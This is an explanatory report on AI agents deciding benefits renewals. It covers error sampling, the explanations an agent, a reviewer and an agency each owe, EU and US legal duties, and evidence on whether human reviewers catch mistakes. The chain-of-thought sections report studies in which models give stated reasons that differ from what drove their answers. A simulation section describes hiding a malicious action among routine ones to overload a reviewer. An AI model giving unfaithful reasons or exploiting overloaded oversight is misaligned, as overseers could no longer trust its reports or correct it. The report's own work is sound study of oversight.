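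Training only on the 800 flagged cases would be worse. The training data would include many files with conflicting documents but none of the clean payslips that the agent confidently misreads. The model might then send reviewers even more files with conflicting documents, and the labels from those reviews would go into the next round of training. In the US tax experiment described earlier, a program that learned mostly from suspicious returns similarly misjudged the rest.

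The sampling weights described earlier can correct the proportions, but they can't make up for a lack of examples. Twelve errors a month is very little to learn from, so the office may need to combine several months of samples or search for more files of the same kind.

Retraining also passes on the reviewers' habits. If they accept plausible rent figures without checking them, the agent will learn to do the same. If the office trained the agent on one reviewer's labels for the eight defensible decisions, that reviewer's view of shared households would become the rule for thousands of claimants without anyone having approved it. The office should leave such cases out of the training data until someone has settled the rule.

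The office should also keep some labelled files out of training, because an agent may do well on files it has already seen. Boban's framework recommends retesting after any new data, new model release or change to the surrounding software. If the office has trained the agent on all its labelled files, it will have none left for retesting.

### AI models as first labellers

Since people can label only a few hundred files a month, an office might have another AI model label all 9,200 unflagged renewals first, but that model may make the same mistakes as the agent. In Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions, the default configuration's label differed from the human coders' on about 365 questions. On 191 of these, all eight configurations gave the same label, so using the other seven to check the default would have missed more than half of the disputed labels.

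A model from another developer might well catch more errors than versions of the same model. But an office can find out only by comparing the model's labels with those of people who haven't seen them.

That comparison also makes an imperfect AI labeller useful. Suppose the AI marks 4% of all 9,200 unflagged renewals as wrong. In the random sample of 400, it marks 18 (4.5%), while people find 12 errors (3%). The AI's rate is 1.5 percentage points too high in the sample, so the office can subtract 1.5 from 4 and estimate an overall error rate of 2.5%. If the AI and the people mostly mark the same files, this estimate will be more precise than the 3% from the sample alone. If they mostly mark different files, it will be less precise, and the office would do better to ignore the AI's labels. Neither estimate includes errors that the people missed.

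## What explanations the agent, the reviewer and the agency must give

Nobody can check an agent's decision, a reviewer's label such as "wrong outcome", or an agency's letter to a claimant without knowing the reasons behind it. Each needs its own explanation because different people will use it. An investigator needs the agent's record to reconstruct the case, perhaps years later. Another reviewer needs the first reviewer's reasons to check her label. The claimant needs a notice that lets her contest the outcome.

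### One renewal, explained three times

In the invented benefits office, a tenant who works shifts for a caterer is due for renewal in September. She earned 1,500 in June, 900 in July and 1,350 in August, an average of 1,250 a month, which is above the income limit of 1,200. Over the past 12 months, she averaged 1,100. The office's rule requires an average over "a period that reflects usual earnings" and doesn't fix its length. In May the caterer wrote to offer her regular weekend shifts, with no end date.

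The decision is borderline because competent officials could choose either period, and the file doesn't show whether the shifts will continue after the summer. The agent uses the three-month period and proposes ending the award, which triggers a flag. A reviewer looks at the file and confirms the outcome.

A poor record from the agent might read: "I carefully considered all the evidence. The claimant's income is above the limit, so the award should end." An investigator couldn't tell from this which documents the agent opened or where it got its income figure. A good record would contain:

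- **Documents opened:** payslips for June to August, the caterer's letter, the tax record for the past 12 months
- **Figures read:** 1,500, 900 and 1,350 from the payslips; 13,200 for the year from the tax record
- **Rule and software:** the version of each in use that day
- **Calculation:** three months, giving 1,250 against a limit of 1,200
- **Alternative:** 12 months, giving 1,100, which would renew the award
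- **Stated reason for the choice:** the letter offers regular weekend shifts
- **Result:** end the award; flagged for that reason

The investigator can now redo the arithmetic and see that the outcome depends entirely on the choice of period.

The reviewer's reason would be poor if it read "Agree with agent, evidence supports outcome", which would fit any file in the office. A good one takes only a few lines:

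> I confirm the decision. Three months is the better guide because the caterer's letter describes added shifts every weekend and gives no end date. If the shifts were only for the summer, I would use 12 months and renew.

A colleague can disagree with this. She might point out that nobody phoned the caterer to ask about the end date, and label the procedure faulty even if the outcome turns out to be right.

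The poor version of the notice is familiar: "Following a review of your circumstances, you no longer qualify. You have the right to appeal." The tenant learns that she can appeal, but not what she would have to show. A better notice would tell her:

> Your award will end on 30 September. The income limit is 1,200 a month, and we worked out your income as 1,250 by averaging your pay for June, July and August. Over the past 12 months your average was 1,100, which is below the limit. We used the shorter period because your employer offered you regular weekend shifts in May. If those shifts are ending, you can send us a message or letter from your employer and we will look again. You can also appeal by 31 October. An AI system proposed this decision, and an official checked it and agreed.

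None of these texts can replace the others. The tenant would struggle to find the one fact she needs in the agent's full record, and her notice leaves out the software version that an investigator needs. If an office had the agent draft the reviewer's reason to save time, the reason would no longer be evidence that the reviewer had thought about the case.

### Australia's advice on chain of thought

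A language model can write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. An agency might see this as a ready-made explanation. In an addendum on agentic AI to its technical standard for public bodies, the Australian Government requires agencies to explain how their agents reach decisions. One option it lists is to use reasoning models and prompts to "think step-by-step" to capture the agent's "thinking process".

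The addendum lists chain of thought as one of the things the explanation "may include". Another is an auditable record of the decision, for use when the reasoning might reveal personal or sensitive information. That exception would cover nearly every benefits case, since an agent can hardly reason about a tenant's earnings without mentioning them. A benefits office that followed the addendum closely would therefore usually rely on the decision record.

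That would be a good result, though privacy is an odd reason for it. The record is also better evidence than the chain of thought. The addendum recommends keeping the prompts that agents create and the inputs and outputs throughout the workflow, but it lists this among the things agencies "should" do, in a part about managing the agent's memory. An investigator would probably need those records more than the chain of thought.

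Asking the agent for step-by-step reasoning can also make the flags almost disappear, as it did in Yorke's experiment. An office that adds such a prompt for transparency should therefore retest its threshold.

### Do stated reasons show what drove the answer?

Researchers call stated reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what actually led to the answer. In one common test, they ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer, then check whether the hint changes the answer and whether the reasoning mentions it. *Thought Branches* (2025), which builds on such tests, notes that a hint can shift a model's answers even if its chain of thought never mentions the hint.

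A benefits file can contain hints that nobody planted. Suppose a caseworker's old note on the tenant reads "probably has other work". The note might lead the agent to choose the period with the higher earnings, even though the agent's stated reason mentions only the caterer's letter. That reason would look sensible, and a reviewer who checked for the letter would find it.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined a related problem in 12 reasoning models with openly available weights. Such models produce a long working text and then a separate answer for the user. The experiment paired 498 exam questions with one of six kinds of misleading hint, including clues in the question's metadata and appeals to the user's opinion. The working text and the answer diverged in 55.4% of the 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. The rate ranged from 19.6% for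 Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

A model might have given some of those wrong answers without any hint, so the hint may not explain all 10,506 cases. The range still matters to an office buying an agent. If the office stores only the visible explanation, its record may differ from the account in the working text, and how often this happens could depend heavily on the supplier's choice of model.

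*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning in pairs of responses by the same model to the same question. Pairs with opposite conclusions had a similarity score of 0.784, 96% of the score for pairs with the same conclusion. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning became significantly less similar when its answer changed.

Similar explanations for opposite outcomes don't prove that the reasons are false. Two officials who disagreed about the tenant would also write much the same about her payslips and differ in a single sentence about the period, and both could be sincere. But the similarity does suggest that a long, careful explanation can support either outcome almost equally well, so its length and care shouldn't reassure anyone.

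Some earlier studies reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) are more encouraging. One found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, although it tested only hints that played on the model's tendency to agree with the user. Another suggested that the working text may be more faithful than the visible output. But researchers have also found frequent unfaithful reasoning in natural settings. In tests on Claude models, researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it to see whether the answer changed. The results indicated that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

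Exam questions with planted hints are very different from benefit files, and many of the models tested are weaker than the best of late 2026. The experiments therefore don't show how often an office's own agent gives unfaithful reasons, but they do give the office good grounds to treat a stated reason as a claim it still has to check.

### What tool logs can establish

A *tool log* is the record that the surrounding software makes whenever the agent opens a document, queries a database, runs a calculation or changes a record. The agent shouldn't be able to write to it. If the agent says in its explanation that it checked the tax record, but the log shows no such query, the explanation is false. The log can also show that the tax record was unavailable at the time, or that the agent entered 1,530 into the calculator when the figure on the payslip was 1,350.

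The log can't show why the agent chose three months. It also can't show that a document affected the choice, since an agent may open a letter and then ignore it. The log could confirm everything in the good record above except the stated reason for the choice.

To test that reason, the office can change the file and run the agent again. Suppose the agent chooses three months in 18 of 20 runs with the caterer's letter in the file, and in 17 of 20 without it. The letter then explains very little of the choice, even if the agent gave it as the reason. If removing the old caseworker's note cuts the figure to 4 of 20, the office has probably found the real influence and should check other files with similar notes. *Thought Branches* uses a finer version of this test, restarting a model at different points in its reasoning to find where a hint takes effect.

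Such tests show how the agent tends to treat a file, not exactly what happened on the day. They also work only if the office has kept the inputs and can still run the same version of the agent. Running 20 copies of a file seems reasonable for appeals, serious errors and a few cases from the random sample, but doing so for every renewal would be wasteful.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

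Some review forms can undermine the reviewer's explanation because they let her accept the machine's answer with a click but require a written reason for rejecting it. The best-documented example comes from Britain's Home Office, whose tool Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action.

The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting information about IPIC before it received internal documents. Its October 2024 report, *Automating the hostile environment*, reports that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. They also have more time to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. According to the documents, the tool's recommendations extend to bail conditions and deportations. Lawyers for affected migrants, quoted in Privacy International's later complaint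 to the regulator, say officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons.

The Home Office's own account, quoted in a decision by the ICO, Britain's information regulator, instead emphasises that a member of staff considers every recommendation and can accept or reject it, with no targets for either. The Home Office also says that IPIC applies business rules, is "not trained" and makes no decisions itself. On that description, IPIC is a fixed rule program that makes recommendations, not an agent.

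The two accounts are compatible. The evidence that the form is one-sided is fairly strong because it comes from the Home Office's own documents. However, the main public source is Privacy International's reading of those documents, and the form may have changed since 2024. Whether the form leads officials to accept bad recommendations can't be determined from the form alone.

Privacy International argues that little stops officials with a backlog from rubber-stamping recommendations, because rejecting one takes more work. Suppose that a written reason takes five minutes in the invented office, and that reviewers override 200 of the 800 flagged renewals. Writing reasons takes about 17 hours a month if only overrides need them, and about 67 if every verdict does. Requiring reasons only for overrides saves the office about 50 hours, but it gives a reviewer who is unsure about a tenant an incentive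 to agree with the agent, because agreeing saves her five minutes.

The office may want reasons for overrides because an override changes an outcome, and an official could use one to favour a friend. Those reasons also help repair the agent. But the one-sided form leaves 600 confirmations that no colleague can test. If the agent and the reviewer both made a mistake about the tenant, the file would contain only the agent's reason and the reviewer's click.

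Writing a one-minute reason for every verdict would take about 13 hours, less than writing five-minute reasons for overrides alone. Each reviewer could use the form to name the fact that decided the case and the document it came from, then give more detail on a random selection of both confirmations and overrides. However, reviewers can fill in a compulsory text box without much thought. The German tax officials who accepted claims as "credible and plausible" had a reason of sorts, but nobody could check it.

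### The right to an explanation in EU law

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on what that means. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient.

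*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, states that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The press release adds that it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, and that handing over an algorithm is not enough. A detailed description of every step is not enough either, according to a legal commentary, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

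The ruling concerned a private company, but the GDPR also binds public bodies. The good notice to the tenant would largely meet the standard, because it identifies the payslips, explains the averaging and shows that a 12-month average would have saved her award, but the complete agent log would not. The word "actually" is also a problem for offices that rely on a chain of thought. If the agent's stated reason isn't what drove its choice, a well-written notice based on that reason may describe a procedure the agent didn't apply.

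A supplier's trade secrets don't automatically override the right to an explanation. If an organisation believes an explanation would reveal them, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. Before buying an agent, a public office should therefore make sure it could produce this information.

This GDPR right covers decisions without meaningful human involvement, so it may not help the tenant, whose case an official reviewed. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could help in such cases. Its current wording, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, lets a person obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of a decision based on its output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right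 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

Article 86 also requires the system to be on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists access to essential services as one of these uses, so a benefits agent would probably count as high-risk.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. The European Commission's slides on its original proposal, circulated in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), explained that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so Article 86 has no practical effect before then. The final amendment postpones the same rules, so this reasoning should still hold.

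Some claimants may have to wait even longer. If a high-risk system is already in service when the classification rules start to apply, the Act generally covers it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. An office that launched its agent in 2027 could argue that it owed no explanation under Article 86 until then. Suppliers replace their models often, so the duty might begin earlier if a new model version counts as a significant change.

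### Reasoned decisions in US law

Under the US federal Administrative Procedure Act, courts must set aside "arbitrary and capricious" agency action, so an agency has to show reasoned decision-making. It may not entirely fail to consider an important aspect of the problem, or rely on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider.

Arvind Salem's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, June 2026) argues that AI makes it hard for courts to police the reasons agencies give. A model's stated reason may not be its actual one. This resembles the legal problem of *pretext*, where an agency gives an acceptable reason for something it did on other grounds. If a model relies on an improper factor, such as race, and the agency follows its recommendation, the agency has relied on that factor too, perhaps without knowing it. Buying models from outside suppliers makes the problem worse,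 because licence terms often keep the training data secret.

Courts can't read officials' minds either, so they check whether the agency followed proper procedures instead of trying to find out its true motives. Salem doubts that they should extend this approach to AI, because agencies have to rely on fallible people but don't have to use AI. Officials also swear an oath and have legal protection if they speak candidly or report wrongdoing, and none of this applies to a model.

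Salem claims that an agency cannot know exactly what an AI considered. That seems right about how a model weighs things, but a good log can at least show which documents it opened. An agency can also rerun a case with a different name or nationality for the claimant and see whether the outcome changes. Such tests can't rule out every improper influence, though they may reveal more than a court could learn about an official's motives. Salem mainly discusses regulatory decisions by federal agencies, and courts may treat individual benefit claims differently.

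In one of Salem's examples, Arkansas hired a company in 2016 to automate its assessments of disabled patients' needs, and the resulting program cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". The stated reason was the real one, but anyone who read it next to the patient's file could have seen that the decision was wrong.

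## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

An office that relies on human review to make its agent safer is assuming four things:

- the wrong decisions reach a reviewer
- she has the time and information to check them
- she can tell a wrong answer from a right one
- she dares to change it

An error goes through if any of these fails, so their success rates multiply. In the invented benefits office, the flags pick out about 42% of the agent's errors. If reviewers notice 70% of those, review stops about 29% of all errors before they take effect. If reviewers then act on only 80% of the errors they notice, the share falls to about 24%.

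### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that they all assume abilities that people mostly lack.

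An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Officials with real discretion to overrule a system often misjudge when to use it. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrode risk-score recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

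None of the policies defines "meaningful" oversight precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should understand how the system works, weigh all the relevant information and be free to disagree. Judges were already free to disagree, and that didn't make their overrides better. Explanations can lead people to trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify. Green also finds it odd that agencies adopt algorithms because they outperform staff and then ask the same staff to check them.

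The other half of the argument is about legitimacy. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing. The tool scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness but was reassured that judges had discretion, and it held that the score must not determine the sentence. Green replies that the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to deserve that influence. The promise of human oversight let the court avoid deciding whether the tool was good enough.

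Much of this evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which reviewers cannot check when they make the decision, but a benefits reviewer who doubts an income figure can look at the payslip. Green's pessimism is therefore less convincing for errors that a document would expose than for judgement calls, such as whether a claimant shares a household with a sister who is sleeping on the sofa.

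### How much time a review gets

Human review can be cursory, as it is at a court in Los Angeles. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment. Court lawyers check the request against more than a dozen requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these lawyers spend four minutes on each case, although the files average about 55 pages. As many as 30,000 requests a year need this review.

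The researchers had law students recheck 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, spending an average of 14 minutes on each. In 4% of them, a major defect, such as the debt being too old, should have prevented the judgment. Another 10% should have led to a smaller judgment, and 32% contained errors that the company should have had to correct first. The 4% is only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be 2% or 8%. The audit also doesn't prove that lack of time caused the misses, because the researchers didn't compare hurried court lawyers with unhurried ones. But four minutes seems too short for anyone to check a dozen requirements in 55 pages.

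Suppose the invented office has six reviewers, each with 130 hours a month for reading files. With 800 flagged renewals and 400 sampled ones, they have 39 minutes per file. If a software update raised the number of flags to 4,100, as many as the strictest setup in Yorke's experiment would produce, the reviewers would have about ten minutes per file. The office would then have to make claimants wait longer or let reviewers skim.

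Skimming can cancel out the benefit of reviewing more files. The office's reviewers find 200 errors in the 800 flagged renewals. If that is 70% of the errors, the files contain about 286. Suppose the office lowers its threshold for flagging and sends the reviewers another 800 files, which contain 44 more errors. If the extra work cuts the share of errors they notice to 50%, they find 165 of the 330 errors, 35 fewer than before, after reading twice as many files.

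By the earlier break-even formula, that drop from 70% to 50% means a case must have a 10% chance of error to be worth reviewing, up from about 7%. An overloaded office should therefore flag fewer cases until it can hire more people.

### A model of the tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this effect for coding agents, which run commands and edit files on a computer. The simulation uses 125 possible actions, from harmless to destructive, many of them deliberately hard to classify. Software gives each one a risk score, and actions above a threshold go to a simulated reviewer. She catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, then becomes less reliable with each further review:

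reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), but never above 1 or below 0.2

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews still catches 80% of dangerous actions at her 35th review, but only 20% from her 65th onwards. Turan then varied the share of actions sent to her.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if she reviews everything |
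|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending more actions to a human reviewer makes the system safer up to a point, then less safe. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. With 50 routine actions as cover, the attack succeeds 40% of the time if the system sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and never if it sends 26%.

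No people took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. It shows that extra review could do harm, but not how quickly real reviewers lose concentration. The high miss rates also come from a weak risk score and a very difficult set of actions, so they aren't forecasts.

The model fits some kinds of casework better than others. A coding agent often waits for someone to approve its next action, and the requests can come in quick succession. The invented office's reviewers read about ten files a day and can leave one until the next day, so they are unlikely to tire in the same way. But at four minutes a case, a Los Angeles court lawyer could see more than 100 cases in a day. Turan also limits the argument to subjective decisions. Where someone can eventually find out the right answer, as with a misread payslip, an office should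 measure how well its reviewers do instead of assuming a curve.

Coders can also rely on tests, which caseworkers don't have. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at the same large technology company. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and one of their habits was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that software is unusual because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified person has to judge the output. With no tests to run, a benefits reviewer in a hurry may rely on the agent's own summary of the file.

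### Whether reviewers can tell a right answer from a wrong one

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist biased advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people in Germany and Italy who worked in human resources or banking. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done on an earlier task, such as adding up numbers.

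One group decided alone. Another received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led professionals to discriminate against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

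But even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Discouragingly, the reviewers rejected much of the useful advice and still absorbed some of the bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. However, picking between applicants for a few euros is quite different from reviewing a benefit decision, and nobody in the study could appeal.

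Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, whose work Gaudeul and colleagues cite, tested whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Those who believed it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it.

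In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Researchers call this *selective adherence*. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants in the Netherlands, again found no automation bias, and it found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, officials can learn to resist this bias, but the effect might fade.

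Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than Green's argument would predict. The county uses a tool to score reports of child abuse and neglect by how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years. Call workers see the score when they decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, workers drew on experience and outside information to pursue cases with low scores.

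That outside information probably explains much of their success. A call worker has heard about the family from the caller and can compare that with the score, while a benefits reviewer who reads only the agent's summary has nothing to compare it with. The study shows that the workers didn't simply accept the scores, though it can't show that every departure from a wrong score led to the right decision. Green cites it as an exception to the general pattern, and also cites research in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse.

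Newer work with language models suggests that how a tool presents its answer matters. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks each legal requirement in a debt case and highlights the relevant lines or tables in the original documents. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those who didn't. It helped most with requirements that take a lot of searching, where it cut errors by up to 62%.

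The students had more time and resources than the court's staff, so the benefit in court could be larger. But an office can't tell from an average gain how often users accepted a wrong recommendation, which is the main concern when people are checking a machine's decision. The assistant was also checking a company's paperwork, whereas someone reviewing an agent would need it to find the agent's mistakes, and it might make the same ones.

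Some research supports the choice to cite documents. Explanations of how a model reached its answer can make people rely on it too much, but Worledge and colleagues cite studies in which showing people evidence they could verify reduced this overreliance. A reviewer checking the misread payslip would learn more from a highlighted line reading "four-weekly" than from three paragraphs on how the agent assessed the claimant's income.

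An AI agent's good track record makes the reviewer's task harder. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging answers from an AI system that they knew was usually, but not always, right. It found that giving these people useful help was difficult. Someone who expects an answer to be right may look for evidence that supports it and stop there. In the invented office's random sample, 97% of the agent's decisions are correct, so a reviewer can reasonably expect the next one to be correct.

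### Whether reviewers dare to change the outcome

A reviewer can notice an error and still not correct it. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the human resources and banking professionals, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They asked for better guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

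The incentives in real programmes can push reviewers the same way, as they do for the clinicians at Medicare's contractors and did for the quality reviewers at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. A benefits reviewer might reason that if she confirms a wrong decision, the system was wrong too, but if she overrides a right one, the mistake is hers alone.

Allegheny County's workers needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides but still overrode wrong scores, so extra steps don't always stop reviewers from overriding. The invented office could reduce the pressure on reviewers by telling them which kinds of doubt justify an override, giving them the results of later appeals, and having someone outside the team that runs the agent assess the reviewers' work.

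### Proof before adoption, and the replies to Green

Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, not that it remove people and let the algorithm run. The more discretion a decision needs and the less trustworthy the algorithm is, the weaker the case for using it. If the agency also wants to rely on human oversight, it would have to show by experiment that the oversight works, first with ordinary people in a laboratory and then with the officials who would do the job. The public or an elected body would review the agency's written case and decide whether to approve it. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how officials used the algorithm.

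The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article from when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, makes a similar demand. Its example is a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. A human was nominally overseeing the car, but it alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision.

One reply to Green is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) identifies several claims for oversight in the literature, including that it reduces bias and error and that it creates accountability by making named people responsible for it. Oversight could create accountability even if reviewers missed many mistakes. But Green argues that this tends to shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the junior staff who operate it. For example, after facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong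 man, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigators.

Reviewers can also catch a machine's errors without being more accurate than the machine overall. Suppose the invented office's reviewers, working alone, would get 8% of renewals wrong, compared with the agent's 5%. They could still improve the results if their mistakes were different from the agent's. Any official who looked at the misread payslip would see the pay period, even if she was worse than the agent at arithmetic. But the improvement depends on her knowing when to trust her own judgment, and Green's evidence is strong enough that the office should have to prove its reviewers know this.

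Imperfect review may still be much better than none, because reviewers who catch only 35% of errors prevent some harm. That is a reasonable argument for keeping reviewers, but a poor one for launching an agent that would be unacceptable without them. If the office justified its agent by assuming that reviewers would catch 90% of flagged errors, and they caught 35%, it should reconsider the agent as well as the reviewers.

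Testing before launch also has a practical weakness, because volunteers reading 20 files in a laboratory won't show how staff review cases four months into a backlog. Green accepts that officials' use of algorithms can change over time, which is why the proposal includes monitoring. A sensible compromise would be to require a trial with the office's own staff before launch, then repeat the tests under normal workloads.

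### Testing a review team

The most direct test of whether reviewers catch errors is to mix files with known answers into their queue. Staff copy closed files, change the personal details and plant a mistake in the agent's decision. The software stops any outcome on these files from reaching the payment system. Reviewers know that some files are tests but can't tell which.

Suppose the hypothetical office seeds 40 errors in a month and reviewers catch 28, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 82%. After six months at the same rate, with 168 of 240 caught, the interval narrows to between 64% and 75%. The monthly figure is precise enough to reveal that a team has stopped reading, but far too imprecise to rank six reviewers, because each would see only about seven seeded errors.

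The planted errors should be as varied as real ones, and some should involve a rule from last year or a persuasive explanation for the wrong outcome. The office should also plant files in which the agent was right, to see how often reviewers replace a correct decision with a wrong one. It should plant files in the random sample separately from the flagged queue, because reviewers expect errors in the queue, where about a quarter of decisions are wrong, but may read 30 sampled files in a row without finding one.

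Seeding can also test assumptions about fatigue. The office can compare how many planted errors reviewers catch early and late in the day, or in quiet and busy weeks. If they catch 80% in quiet weeks and 45% in busy ones, the office knows how much its backlog reduces error detection.

Time per case is easier to collect but harder to interpret. An experienced reviewer may need only two minutes for a simple file, and a slow one may be doing other work. Very short reviews are still informative, because nobody can check four documents in 20 seconds, and the system's log will show whether the reviewer opened them. Comparing times on the seeded files is more useful. If reviewers spend five minutes on the errors they miss and 30 minutes on those they catch, they probably need more time, but if they spend 30 minutes on both, they may need better training or information that isn't in the file.

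The override rate is the easiest figure to produce, but a low one is ambiguous. Suppose the invented office's rate falls from 25%, or 200 of the 800 flagged renewals, to 5%. Two very different offices could report that figure:

| | Better agent | Idle reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among 800 flagged | 57 | 286 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 70% | 14% |
| Overrides | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions that take effect | 17 | 246 |

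Someone who saw only the 40 overrides couldn't tell these offices apart. Testing each team with 40 seeded errors would show the difference, because the first team would catch about 28 and the second about six.

A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are diligent either. The American judges who kept defendants in jail against the tool's advice often overrode it. When a second official rereads a random sample of files, the office should therefore also compare overrides across groups of claimants to look for selective adherence.

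Some guidance treats reviewers' very frequent agreement with a machine as a sign that the decision is really automated, which matters for the legal test of meaningful human involvement. Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake, because reviewers who had to override 10% of decisions would have to override correct ones in a month when the agent got only 3% wrong.

### The dispute over staffing

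Some US officials think the government can no longer keep a person in every loop. According to Will, Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who called the practice "untenable" after cuts, argued in October 2026 that agents should do the work and report back, with minimal privileges, a good risk management framework and continuous monitoring of networks and tools. These are mostly security controls. They could stop an agent from opening files it doesn't need, but wouldn't reveal that it had misread a payslip in a file it was supposed to open.

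At the Department of Transportation, the argument for removing human review is about scale. The agency that oversees trucking companies handles about 500,000 inspections a year and believes that many fraudulent companies escape them. FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* reports that Ankur Saini, a chief product and technology officer there, said in May that people have to leave the loop for such uses, or "your human will always be your limiting factor". Saini proposed handing over "benign decisions" and gave modest examples, such as having an agent ask a company for documents.

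Other officials reject the idea. Melody Bell of the Department of Energy told the same conference that her part of the department would "never take the human being out of the equation". Tiffany Swygert of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services said the agency would never replace humans because its work is too complex. At the October event, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping humans in the loop. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, where the adult remains responsible. Kevin Walsh, a director at the Government Accountability Office, doubted that the government has enough oversight or understands the technology well enough.

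The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. An office can keep all its staff and still let an agent decide some cases alone, and Swygert's own agency does something close to this with approvals in its WISeR programme. Saini didn't propose letting an agent shut down a trucking company. They disagree over which decisions are benign, and neither side offered evidence on how many errors its reviewers catch.

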